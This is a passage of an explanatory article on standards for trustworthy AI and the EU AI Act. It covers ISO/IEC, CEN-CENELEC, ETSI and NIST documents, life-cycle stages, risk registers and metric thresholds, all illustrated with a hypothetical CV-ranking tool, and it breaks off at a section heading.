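# Technical standards for trustworthy AI: transparency, controllability, bias, robustness and testing across the life cycle

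## What the standards are and what they mean by trustworthy

A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out agreed terms, requirements or methods for a product, process or organisation. Standards set the size of shipping containers and the shape of electrical plugs, for example. Several bodies have been writing standards for artificial intelligence for roughly a decade, and much of that work is labelled "trustworthy AI". It covers what a system's makers should document, how far people can intervene in its operation, whether it treats groups of people unfairly, and how well it copes with conditions its makers did not plan for. It aims to turn broad principles into properties that people can specify, measure and check.

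In Europe the standards work has a legal purpose. The EU's AI Act of 2024, amended in 2026, already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Act's strictest product requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are AI systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring. In a hypothetical case, a company (the provider, in the Act's terms) builds a tool that ranks job applications, and an employer (the deployer) buys it and uses it to decide whom to interview. The Act requires the provider to make the tool sufficiently transparent and appropriately accurate, but lawmakers largely left standards to define how transparent and accurate it must be and how to show that it is.

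### Voluntary documents with careful verbs

A standard is not binding by itself. The employer could write a standard's number into the purchase contract, which would oblige the provider to comply. A law can also refer to a standard. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that the legal effect in the EU comes from a citation in the Official Journal, the Union's gazette, rather than from the standard itself. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but the law still applies. The British Standards Institution warns in *BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023), its edition of the main AI vocabulary, that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

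Standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. Anyone who claims conformity has to satisfy every applicable requirement, but can depart from a recommendation and still conform. Drafters also label each clause as normative, which makes it part of what a user conforms to, or informative, which makes it explanation. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, bans "must" from its documents except in quotations.

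ETSI (2025), a report that maps the institute's work onto the AI Act, reproduces the list of documentation elements from ETSI's transparency specification. The mandatory elements include a statement of the system's purpose that a layperson can understand and the identity of each data source. A description of how the provider judged the quality of the data, which is where an account of bias belongs, is only "strongly recommended". The provider of the ranking tool could therefore name every archive of old applications it trained on, leave out whether those archives favoured men, and still supply all the mandatory elements.

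### The bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles AI. According to ISO, SC 42 dates from 2017 and the American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat. SC 42 writes vocabularies, guidance, measurement methods and management standards for use worldwide.

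CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint committee on AI is JTC 21. The committee's work includes adopting suitable international standards, but its documents are meant "to underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values", according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act.

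About half of the international programme and two-thirds of the European one were still drafts or projects in July 2026. That month, Portail Qualité counted 44 published standards and 48 in development for SC 42, the international committee, and 18 published and 35 in development for JTC 21, the European one. In December 2020, ISO had counted 6 published SC 42 standards and 22 in development, updates included.

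ETSI divides its AI work among specialised committees because AI is usually a means rather than the end product, according to *ETSI Activities in the field of Artificial Intelligence* (Mueck, Forbes and colleagues, 2023). Its committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence (TC SAI) writes about attacks, data supply chains and explanations of AI processing, while TC MTS works on testing methods. ETSI is not drafting the standards that the Commission requested for the Act, though its experts and those of JTC 21 can attend each other's meetings. ETSI's documents are free to download, whereas ISO sells most of its own, including its overview of AI trustworthiness, which costs 196 Swiss francs.

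NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use. IEEE, an American professional association of engineers, writes its own standards, including IEEE 7000-2021 on handling ethical concerns during system design.

### Four kinds of document

A technical report surveys a subject and contains no requirements, so nobody can conform to one. A technical specification can contain requirements, and ISO and IEC publish one when a field is still developing or when there is too little agreement for a full standard. ETSI's baseline security requirements for AI, TS 104 223, are also a technical specification.

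A management standard sets requirements for an organisation rather than for its products. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, covers the policies and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. If the provider of a candidate-ranking tool holds a 42001 certificate, an employer learns that the provider manages its work in an orderly way, but very little about whether the tool picks good candidates.

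The national members of CEN and CENELEC must give a European Standard, which has the prefix EN, the status of a national standard. They don't have to do this for an international standard. The cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft that JTC 21 sent out for comment in May, states this requirement. The same text can become an international, European and national standard. ISO and IEC published their AI vocabulary, 22989, in July 2022. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European Standard, and in July 2023 BSI renumbered the British edition to match.

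### A definition that leaves much open

According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, "trustworthiness" had no common meaning across the committee until a group of its experts collected contributions and identified what they had in common. The resulting definition, in ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), is the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way".

Whether a system is trustworthy under this definition depends on who the stakeholders are. In hiring, an employer expects a tool to quickly produce a short list of people who will do the job well, while an applicant with a five-year career gap expects that the gap will not rule her out. The tool could meet the employer's expectation, with figures to prove it, and fail to meet hers. ISO/IEC add that the relevant characteristics vary with context, sector and product, but the definition includes no rule for ranking stakeholders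 who want different things. A crude keyword filter would also meet the expectations of applicants who have come to expect nothing better.

The demand for verification is the more useful half of the definition. ISO/IEC explain it as measurability and objective evidence, so a provider's reputation or promise does not count. The demand has already changed the wording of other definitions. The 2022 AI vocabulary defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under "any" circumstances, and the trustworthiness vocabulary replaces "any" with "a variety of". A laboratory cannot test a system under every circumstance, but it can work through a list of varied ones. However, whoever writes the list decides how much "robust" means. An expectation that nobody knows how to measure, such as an applicant's wish for a fair hearing, is also easy to leave out.

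There is also no fixed set of properties. ISO/IEC's general list gives fifteen characteristics, introduced by "for instance", including accountability, accuracy, transparency and usability. It omits fairness, freedom from bias, explainability and predictability, all of which appear in the trustworthiness chapter of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the AI vocabulary numbered 22989. A provider could therefore work through the whole general list without addressing fairness, the property that rejected applicants are most likely to ask about.

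Standards documents can define the same term differently. hollobit's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* compares definitions from different ISO/IEC documents. A report on testing defines an autonomous system as one that works for sustained periods without human intervention, while ISO/IEC 22989 says it must be able to modify its own goal or intended domain of use. The ranking tool, left to sort applications over a weekend, is autonomous under the testing report's definition but not under 22989's.

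For these reasons, "trustworthy" does not work well as a grade or a seal. ISO and IEC do not offer one, and their 2020 overview, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence*, excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. A checkable claim has to be narrower, naming a property, the people who expect it and the evidence for it.

### Properties that depend on each other, and collide

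The properties overlap. ISO/IEC define information security as preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability, and note that it can also involve accountability and reliability. Improving security therefore tends to improve some of the other properties.

Strengthening one property can sometimes weaken another. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that investigators can trace what happened if something goes wrong. ETSI points out that an AI system can make decisions so fast that storing a detailed record of each one could overload it, so more accountability would mean less availability. ETSI advises keeping what makes the rationale for a decision clear, rather than a full record of every decision.

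That is sensible for a system that manages network traffic. It is much less convincing for the ranking tool, which works under little time pressure and whose rejected applicants have good reason to want the full record. Mueck and colleagues similarly argue that understanding the software that charges an electric car matters less than understanding the software that drives it. The right balance depends on the use, so, as Bisconti and Galisai argue, a general standard can prescribe what to measure but cannot set a pass mark that makes sense in every sector.

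### The life cycle

Evidence about a system also goes out of date, so the standards follow a system from first idea to shutdown. ISO/IEC divide this life cycle into eight stages. For the ranking tool they would look roughly like this:

- **Inception.** The provider settles what the tool is for, what could go wrong and whether the job needs AI at all.
- **Design and development.** Engineers collect and prepare past applications and train a model on them.
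- **Verification and validation.** Testers check that the tool meets its specification (verification) and that it suits its intended purpose (validation).
- **Deployment.** The employer connects the tool to its recruitment system.
- **Operation and monitoring.** The tool ranks real applicants while staff watch for faults.
- **Continuous validation.** Testers keep checking the live model against new data.
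- **Re-evaluation.** Provider and employer consider whether the tool still does what they need, and may send it back to development.
- **Retirement.** They switch it off and deal with the model and the data left behind.

ETSI's specification TS 104 223 groups thirteen security principles into five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. These phases match the ISO/IEC stages fairly well. ETSI includes testing in development, while ISO/IEC makes it a separate stage, and ETSI's maintenance phase covers most of what ISO/IEC divides among monitoring, continuous validation and re-evaluation. Both schemes end with disposal. This step is easy to neglect, but an abandoned ranking model remains stored alongside thousands of people's career histories.

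ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), covers the work within the stages. It builds on the existing process standards for software and systems. It keeps some processes unchanged, modifies others, and adds new ones for AI, such as data engineering and continuous validation. Stages can repeat, overlap or occur in reverse order, as when a model that fails a test goes back to the designers.

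The example life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989 called for continuous validation only where a system keeps learning after release. The 2023 text corrects this by dropping the condition, because a model that never changes can still become outdated. Applicants may start writing their CVs with chatbots, so that the incoming data no longer resemble the training data (data drift). The employer may also begin to want different qualities in its recruits, so that the old ranking is no longer the right one (concept drift).

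To conform to 5338, an organisation must carry out every process, activity and task in it, or justify and document leaving out any that are irrelevant. Conformity therefore depends on how the organisation works. The drafters warn that formal tests of a model's correctness are inherently limited in what they can guarantee.

### Which article, which standard

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain the product requirements for high-risk systems. The ETSI entries below follow ETSI's own mapping. The other entries match articles to documents by subject. Their titles and status come from Portail Qualité and ISO's SC 42 catalogue, as of June and July 2026. "prEN" marks a draft European Standard.

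| AI Act article | What it asks for | JTC 21 (European) | SC 42 (international) | ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 | ISO/IEC 23894 | TS 102 165-1 |
| 10 | Data quality and governance, including bias | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 on bias | ISO/IEC 5259 series; TS 12791 on bias | TR 104 048; TR 104 032 |
| 11 | Technical documentation | No dedicated title among the major drafts | No dedicated title among the major standards | Standards catalogued in TR 104 029 |
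| 12 | Record-keeping | prEN 18229-1 | ISO/IEC 24970 (final draft) | GR SAI 009, to protect the logs |
| 13 | Transparency towards deployers | prEN 18229-2 | ISO/IEC 12792 | TS 104 224 |
| 14 | Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | ISO/IEC 42105 (final draft) | TS 104 223, Principle 4 |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | prEN 18281 on computer vision; prEN 18282 on cybersecurity | ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks | TS 104 223; TR 104 222 |

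ETSI cautions that conformity to a document in its mapping does not give complete assurance of conformity to the article listed beside it. Article 15 explicitly requires robustness, but none of the major European drafts on Luxembourg's list has the word in its title, and the SC 42 series on robustness covers only neural networks.

Every entry in the European column was still a draft in July, though some were well advanced. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, had gone out for comment on 28 May. JTC 21 had by then finished one standard written expressly for the Act, EN 18286. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced on 19 October that the standard's reference had appeared in the Official Journal. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system under Article 17, which regulates how the provider runs its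 organisation, not how the ranking tool performs.

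## Finding vulnerabilities and rating their impact

Providers cannot look for every possible fault in a system, so under the standards they use risk management to decide which faults to look for and which to fix first. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, its data or its use that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone attacks the system. Risk combines how likely that harm is with how severe it would be. In the job-application ranking tool, years of lopsided hiring in the training data are a vulnerability, and the harm is that a qualified applicant never gets an interview.

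The clauses of prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's draft on AI risk management, follow roughly the order in which a provider would work. The provider states what the system is for and how people might misuse it, lists what could go wrong, and traces each weakness to a harm and the people it would hurt. It then estimates likelihood and severity, decides what to do about each risk, records the risk that remains, and repeats the process when something changes.

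### From purpose to harm

The draft uses the AI Act's definition of intended purpose, which includes anything the provider writes in sales and promotional material, as well as in the instructions. If the provider advertises that a system can pick future managers, that use is part of its intended purpose, even if the instructions mention only warehouse jobs.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside a system's intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour, whether intentional or not. A recruiter with 900 applications and one free afternoon will probably read the twenty top-ranked ones and reject the rest unread, whatever the instructions advise. The provider has to analyse that behaviour rather than leave it to the employer.

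ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 overview of AI trustworthiness, provides a ready-made list of vulnerabilities. The examples in the right-hand column below are invented.

| Group in TR 24028 | What it includes | Example in the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Security threats | Data poisoning, adversarial attacks, model stealing, attacks on hardware | An applicant hides text in a CV to raise its rank |
| Privacy threats | Data acquisition, data preparation and modelling, queries to the model | Someone queries the model until it reveals details of a past applicant |
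| Bias, unpredictability and opaqueness | One heading for each | Two nearly identical CVs land 300 places apart and nobody can explain why |
| Specification | Errors in defining what the system should do | The provider defines a good recruit as one who stayed for two years |
| Implementation | Data preparation, modelling, model updates, software defects | An update reshuffles the applicants overnight |
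| Use | How people interact with the system; misapplication of systems that behave realistically like humans | Recruiters stop reading low-ranked applications |
| Hardware faults | Faults in the machines that run the system | A failing server corrupts some of the scores |

The overview's chapter on mitigation covers transparency, explainability, controllability, bias, privacy, robustness, hardware faults, functional safety and testing, but unevenly. Explainability takes up more than three pages, while the entries on privacy, robustness and reducing bias all begin on the same page. The overview sets no requirements or levels of trustworthiness, so a provider that works through every entry receives no rating and still has to find out which entries matter for its own product.

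Each entry then needs an explanation of how it could lead to harm. The draft European standard distinguishes a hazard, a potential source of harm, from a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to it. In the ranking tool, the hazard is that the model has learned from old hiring data to mark down career gaps. The hazardous situation begins when a woman who spent five years caring for a parent applies, and the harm occurs when the employer rejects her because of her rank. Writing out these steps shows where the harm can be prevented. The provider can change the data, or the employer can keep some applications away from the tool or have a person read the low-ranked ones.

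The documents define harm differently. ISO/IEC define it in the overview as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The woman with the career gap has suffered no harm under that definition unless the rejection makes her ill. CEN-CENELEC add interference with fundamental rights and explain in a note that such interference need not involve material loss. On that reading, discrimination would count as harm even if the employer would have rejected the applicant anyway.

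The draft also covers vulnerable groups, who are more exposed than others. Its notes mention people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood and people in temporary difficulty, such as job loss. A large share of job applicants fit these descriptions. The provider can consult vulnerable groups directly or through what the draft calls proxies, such as advocacy groups and independent experts.

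### A register with three lines

Providers usually record the results in a risk register, a table with one line for each risk. The short example below, for the ranking tool, uses invented figures. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs within a year of use. Severity runs from 0 to 100 and takes account of how many people the harm reaches and how hard it is to undo. The score is likelihood multiplied by severity.

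| Vulnerability | Harm, and who suffers it | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past hiring data penalise career gaps | Qualified applicants, mostly women, lose interviews | 30% | 60 | 18 |
| Software misreads CVs with unusual layouts | Applicants get a rank far below their merits | 80% | 20 | 16 |
| Weak protection of stored CVs | Strangers obtain applicants' personal histories | 5% | 90 | 4.5 |

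On these figures, the provider should start with the career gaps. But if a second assessor looked at the same training data and put the likelihood of that problem at 20% instead of 30%, its score would drop from 18 to 12 and the misread CVs would move to the top, even though the tool had not changed. The order flips at about 27%, and a provider that has never sold the tool before has no data to distinguish 25% from 30%. The leak would need a likelihood above 20% to take first place, which is four times the estimate, but how safe that margin is depends on the evidence for the 5%.

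The scores in the severity column are even less reliable. Multiplying by them treats discrimination as exactly three times as bad as a misread CV, and no measurement supports that ratio. CEN-CENELEC note that their definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure, so a provider could use words such as "minor" and "serious" instead. Words avoid the false precision, but they make it harder for an outsider to see how the provider reached its ranking.

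Next, the provider compares each risk with its criteria for acceptable risk. The draft requires the provider to establish objective criteria but does not specify acceptable levels. If the provider sets the limit at a score of 10, the first two risks need work. If it sets the limit at 20, none of them does, and its documentation could look just as orderly. The definition of acceptable risk limits this discretion somewhat by referring to the current values of society rather than the provider's preferences, and an annex deals with the objective evidence behind the criteria, but the provider still interprets society's values.

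The draft has a hierarchy of risk control for treating risks. In product safety, such a hierarchy normally puts a safer design first, protective measures second and warnings last. Suppose the provider retrains the model without employment dates or anything that reveals them, and estimates that this cuts the first likelihood to 10%. It also has recruiters reread every application that the software has trouble parsing, which cuts the second to 30%. Both scores fall to 6. But the rereading puts copies of CVs on dozens of recruiters' laptops, which doubles the chance of a leak to 10% and brings its score to 9.

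Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. Every risk now scores under 10, but the leak has gone from the smallest risk to the largest, partly because of the treatment for another risk. The draft therefore requires an evaluation of the overall residual risk as well as of each individual risk. Three acceptable risks can affect the same person, for example an applicant with a career gap and an unusual CV whose file then leaks.

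The register also goes out of date, since a model update or data drift can change how likely a risk is. The draft includes clauses on collecting, reviewing and acting on information after sale, all of which goes into a risk management file. The file also holds the test plan, because the provider should use the register to choose which tests to run.

### Whose risk

The same cycle can serve quite different aims. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), numbered 23894, builds on ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations. Risk here means the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on the organisation's own objectives. The steps in the European edition (ISO/IEC, 2024) are similar, going from context and criteria through identification, analysis and evaluation to treatment and monitoring.

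Suppose the provider keeps its original likelihoods but rates severity by how much each failure would harm the company. Rejected applicants rarely learn why a tool ranked them low, so the career gaps might get a severity of 10 and the misread CVs a 2. A leak would bring fines, headlines and lost customers, so its severity stays at 90. The scores become 3 for the career gaps, 1.6 for the misread CVs and 4.5 for the leak. The leak moves from last place in the register to first, and discrimination is rated as a modest business problem.

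*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes fundamental differences between risk management under the Act and in existing international work. The Act is concerned with risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals, while the international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations. The brief also notes that a document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so it could not give that presumption even if it focused on risks to individuals.

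ISO/IEC 23894 does consider people outside the organisation. It advises organisations to seek dialogue with diverse groups, who can help define fairness criteria and spot people whose data make them outliers, and to monitor effects on equitable outcomes, privacy, employment and human rights. It also warns that standards define "risk" in significantly different ways, which often causes confusion. But a company can follow all of this advice, learn exactly how applicants are harmed, and still rate that harm by its effect on the company.

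ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on assessing how a system affects individuals, groups and society. The assessor describes the system, its data, its intended and unintended uses and the place where it will run, including the languages spoken there, and then sets out benefits and harms. The standard also covers thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits and a sample template. For the ranking tool, this assessment would be the natural place to record what a wrongful rejection means to the person rejected. The organisation then includes the findings in its overall risk assessment and weighs them against its other concerns.

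In the US, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) deals with risks to individuals, organisations, society and the environment. Of its four functions, "govern" covers the organisation's policies and responsibilities and applies throughout, while "map", "measure" and "manage" can apply to a particular system, to establish its context and risks, assess those risks, and act on them. NIST are now revising the framework because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told them to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 text lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, so a provider that relies on that text for the career-gap risk should watch for changes in wording.

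A more recent American draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), written for NIST, covers only risk to the organisation. It uses registers of technology risk as input to a company-wide risk profile. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the aim is to describe these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with non-technical risks. This is a sensible way to budget, but it counts harm to a rejected applicant only if the harm also affects the organisation, for example through a lawsuit or press coverage.

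By contrast, the European draft excludes "managing risk faced by organizations" from its scope. It covers damage to property, the environment or infrastructure only where that damage can affect people's health, safety or rights.

| Document | Whose loss counts | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | The organisation's, with attention to effects on others | Guidance | Published 2023; European Standard since 2024 |
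| ISO/IEC 42005 | That of individuals, groups and society | Guidance | Published May 2025 |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | That of people, organisations, society and the environment | Voluntary framework | Published 2023; under revision |
| prEN 18228 | That of people, in health, safety and fundamental rights | Requirements and guidance | Draft |

In Germany the public could comment on CEN-CENELEC's draft, prEN 18228, until 11 November 2026, and the planned publication date is 30 March 2027. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards, under which a draft that passes the enquiry stage can skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry are left for the next version. If prEN 18228 takes that route, even a sound objection to how it handles rights could come too late for the first edition.

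### Why rate risks at all

The alternative to a risk-based approach is a fixed list of rules for every system, which is hard to write sensibly. A limit of one wrong answer in a hundred would be needlessly strict for a shop's chatbot and dangerously lax for a device that sets insulin doses. JRC therefore expects standards to set clear requirements for the process, the outcomes it must achieve and the evidence that a measure works, including tests with suitable metrics and thresholds. It does not expect them to prescribe a treatment for every system.

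Rating risks also helps providers decide what to work on first. A provider with ten weeks of engineering time will prevent more harm by starting with the largest risk than by dividing the time equally across the risk register. Regulators also prioritize by risk. The AI Act bans a few practices, puts heavy requirements on high-risk systems and leaves most others alone. OCC (2026), a framework for examiners of American banks from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers.

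A register also requires the provider to write down its guesses. Readers can then ask where the 30% came from, whereas a general assurance that the company takes fairness seriously gives them no specific estimate to question.

Those guesses are also the method's weakest point. People normally estimate likelihood from experience, but there is little experience with new kinds of systems. ISO/IEC acknowledge that historical information on AI can be limited, and that intellectual property rights or contracts may prevent a provider from tracking how customers use its product. The provider of the ranking tool, for example, may never learn how many people each employer rejected.

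Defenders can reply that a rough estimate is better than none, and that a provider can use a range instead of a single figure. If the career-gap risk lies anywhere between 10% and 50%, its score lies between 6 and 30, and the provider should find out more before ranking it. A pilot with a few thousand old applications would narrow that range quickly, but it wouldn't help estimate the chance that someone invents a new way of extracting CVs from a model. For failures whose likelihood can't be measured, severity is a better guide than a made-up percentage.

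The objection about rights is more fundamental. A score lets many small annoyances outweigh a few serious wrongs, and rights are supposed to protect people from that trade-off. CEN-CENELEC partly address this by distinguishing absolute rights, which nobody may limit under any circumstances, from qualified rights, which the law permits interference with under certain conditions. Absolute rights cannot be traded off at all, and a severity score of 60 does not help determine whether the legal conditions for interfering with a qualified right are met. The draft has an annex on fundamental rights, which includes how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them.

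So the provider can reasonably use the register to decide what to fix first, but not to excuse the problems it leaves unfixed. If the retrained tool still discriminates unlawfully against one applicant in a thousand, a residual score of 6 does not make that lawful.

The provider sets the criteria, makes the estimates and pays for any repairs, so it gains from a low score. In the register above, lowering the career-gap likelihood from 30% to 16% would be enough to bring the risk under the provider's own limit of 10. No outsider has to check these estimates before a hiring system is sold. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of systems in areas such as employment and education follow an internal control procedure, without an independent assessment body.

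The draft's safeguards are requirements for staff competence, management responsibilities and records. These make a dishonest estimate easier to expose later, if somebody checks. Outside assessors would help only partly, since Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the reliance on private assessors who have contracts with the providers they assess. An easier improvement would be to set the acceptability criteria before anyone sees the scores.

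Sorting systems by use is also difficult when a model has no single use. The ranking tool is high-risk because it ranks job applicants, but a general-purpose language model can write a restaurant menu or compare CVs. The JRC explains that the Commission's request for standards leaves out the Act's obligations for general-purpose models but covers high-risk systems that contain one. If the ranking tool runs on another company's model, its provider must therefore analyse a component that it did not train and may not be able to inspect. If an employer instead pastes applications into an ordinary chatbot, hiring is not part of the chatbot's stated purpose. According to the draft, a deployer can count as a provider in certain circumstances, but a small firm that has just become one is unlikely to know it and even less likely to have a risk management file.

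Under one branch of the Act, an AI component in a product such as a toy or a machine is high-risk only if existing product law already requires an outside assessment of that product. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this classification does not adequately consider the risks specific to AI. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which oversees assessors, so one would expect them to take assessment seriously. Their point holds regardless, because the lawmakers who wrote those rules for older products did not have machine learning in mind.

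Classifying by the power of the model instead would put the menu writer under the same rules as the recruiter, and so lose the proportionality that makes the approach attractive. A better remedy is for a chatbot's provider to consider, in the first step of the cycle, how people will predictably use it, which now includes sorting job applicants.

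## Turning a principle into a metric and a threshold

Once a provider has decided which risks to treat, it needs a way to tell whether the treatment worked. The principle that a system should protect personal data is hard to test directly, but a tester can check a limit such as "no more than 0.5% of outputs contain personal data" by counting outputs. Providers make some of their most important choices during operationalisation, the process of turning a principle into a limit and measuring whether the system meets it.

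ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) sets out these steps in order. ETSI (2026) announced it on 27 January as a response to one-off audits going out of date when a provider retrains a model or the data change. Under TS 104 008, software repeats the measurements at set intervals, compares the results with the limits and updates the system's conformity status.

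### From a law to a measurement

The provider first compiles a conformity specification, a document that collects the requirements from laws, standards, contracts and the provider's own policies. Where requirements conflict, binding law takes precedence over harmonised standards, and harmonised standards over industry practice and internal policy. Five more steps follow, and the right-hand column below applies them to the job-application ranking tool, using invented figures.

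| Step | What it has to contain | Example for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity specification | The requirements that apply, with their sources | Article 15 of the AI Act, on accuracy |
| Quality dimensions | The properties at stake, including at least unwanted bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Accuracy |
| Risks | What could go wrong under each dimension | The software misreads CVs with unusual layouts |
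| Requirements | A clear and measurable rule for each risk, how often to check it, and a reason for any threshold | The tool reads employment dates correctly; check monthly and at each release |
| Metrics | A precisely defined quantity with a unit | Percentage of CVs with at least one wrong date; limit 2% |
| Measurements | The method, tools and input data, how long to keep the evidence, and known sources of uncertainty | A script compares the tool's reading of 2,000 CVs with transcripts that people made by hand |

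Each item refers to earlier ones, so an auditor who sees a result of 1.7% can trace it to Article 15. The provider writes the whole chain in a machine-readable form that also configures the monitoring software. If the ranking tool runs on another company's model, the provider can add a measurement that queries that company's assessment results. This helps when the provider cannot inspect the model, but it means relying on limits that the supplier chose.

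This process can exclude some difficult matters early. A source belongs in the conformity specification only if someone can derive metrics from it. Any risk the provider accepts is also dropped from the assessment. If a provider set its limit for acceptable risk high enough to accept every risk in its register, it would have nothing left to measure.

ETSI's rules on uncertainty are also fairly lenient. The provider "shall" identify known sources of uncertainty, including random variation in the system and in the tools, but only "should" quantify or otherwise document the variation, for example with a confidence interval.

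### The quality model in ISO/IEC 25059

TS 104 008 leaves the provider to find any quality dimensions beyond the four it lists. ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024), the European edition of ISO/IEC 25059, offers a catalogue. It extends SQuaRE, a family of software quality standards, to AI. SQuaRE divides quality into characteristics and sub-characteristics, and gives formulas for measuring each sub-characteristic. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019) uses the example of reliability, which has maturity as a sub-characteristic. One measure of maturity is the mean time between failures, which is operating time divided by the number of failures, so a server that fails four times in 1,000 hours scores 250 hours.

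SQuaRE has one model for product quality, which concerns the system itself, and another for quality in use, which concerns what happens when people work with it. ISO/IEC 25059 adds robustness, user controllability and other sub-characteristics to the product quality model, and adds societal and ethical risk mitigation to the quality-in-use model.

ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2022), a draft of the first edition, also amends functional correctness. It explains that a certain error rate is normal in machine learning, so evaluators need to measure correct and incorrect results carefully. Payroll software that adds up wages wrongly has a bug, but a tool that ranks applicants may misjudge some of them and still be working as designed, so somebody has to decide how many misjudgements are acceptable.

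Functional adaptability is how well a system learns from new data and its own past actions. Setting even a minimum score for it would be a mistake. According to the draft, more adaptability is not always better, because a system that learns from its earlier decisions can reinforce a human bias.

CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the draft second edition, adds a model for AI services and puts environmental sustainability under performance efficiency. The product model still has no separate entry for fairness, which appears in a note on societal and ethical risk mitigation, alongside privacy, the rule of law and labour practices. Voting on the draft closed on 12 March 2026, and *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page on the software-architecture site arc42, lists it as a final draft. The 2023 edition remains current until ISO publishes the new one.

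ISO/IEC 25059 provides consistent terminology and a list that a provider can use to check its requirements for gaps. It does not set pass marks, and the formulas belong in a companion document. TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024) gives guidance on evaluating a system with the 25059 quality model. Its planned replacement, ISO's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, is to contain a set of quality measures. A provider can therefore take the names of properties from 25059, but it still needs the rest of ETSI's chain.

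### A leak rate of 0.3%

One of ETSI's worked examples is an assistant that summarises customer-support tickets and drafts replies. The main risk is that it copies names, email addresses or phone numbers into its summaries or logs. Answers and logs must therefore contain no clear-text personal data, and the provider checks this weekly and whenever it deploys a new version. The metric is the proportion of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data, with a limit of 0.5%. The scanner uses text patterns to find email addresses and phone numbers, and a language model to find names. The sample report for July 2025 gives a rate of 0.3% and the status "pass".

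The requirement permits no leaks, but the limit allows one in 200 outputs. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners can raise false alarms.

The report doesn't give a sample size, which makes the pass hard to judge. If the scanner checked 1,000 outputs and found 3 leaks, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that count, would run from about 0.06% to 0.87%. The true rate could then easily be above the limit. The same measured rate means more in a larger sample:

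| Leaks found | Outputs scanned | Measured rate | 95% interval | Does it establish a rate below 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.87% | No |
| 15 | 5,000 | 0.3% | 0.17% to 0.49% | Just |
| 30 | 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.20% to 0.43% | Yes |

These intervals assume a random sample and independent leaks. If one faulty reply template caused all 30 leaks, the uncertainty would be greater. Even a sample with no leaks must be fairly large to support such a low limit. Weekly checks make the problem worse for a small provider. If its assistant produces 250 outputs a week, the provider passes with one leak (0.4%) and fails with two (0.8%), so its status would change largely by chance.

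A larger sample also doesn't correct errors in the scanner. If a scanner raises no false alarms but misses half of all leaks, it would give a rate of 0.3% when the true rate was 0.6%, and testing 10,000 outputs would only produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. A scanner that wrongly flags 0.3% of clean outputs would also give a rate of 0.3% for an assistant that never leaks.

ETSI requires the uncertainty assessment to cover any AI inside a testing tool, which would include the model the scanner uses to look for names. But the example specification has no entry for the scanner's error rates. The provider could estimate them by mixing a few hundred known leaks into clean outputs and counting how many the scanner finds and how many false alarms it raises.

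### A drift index of 0.27

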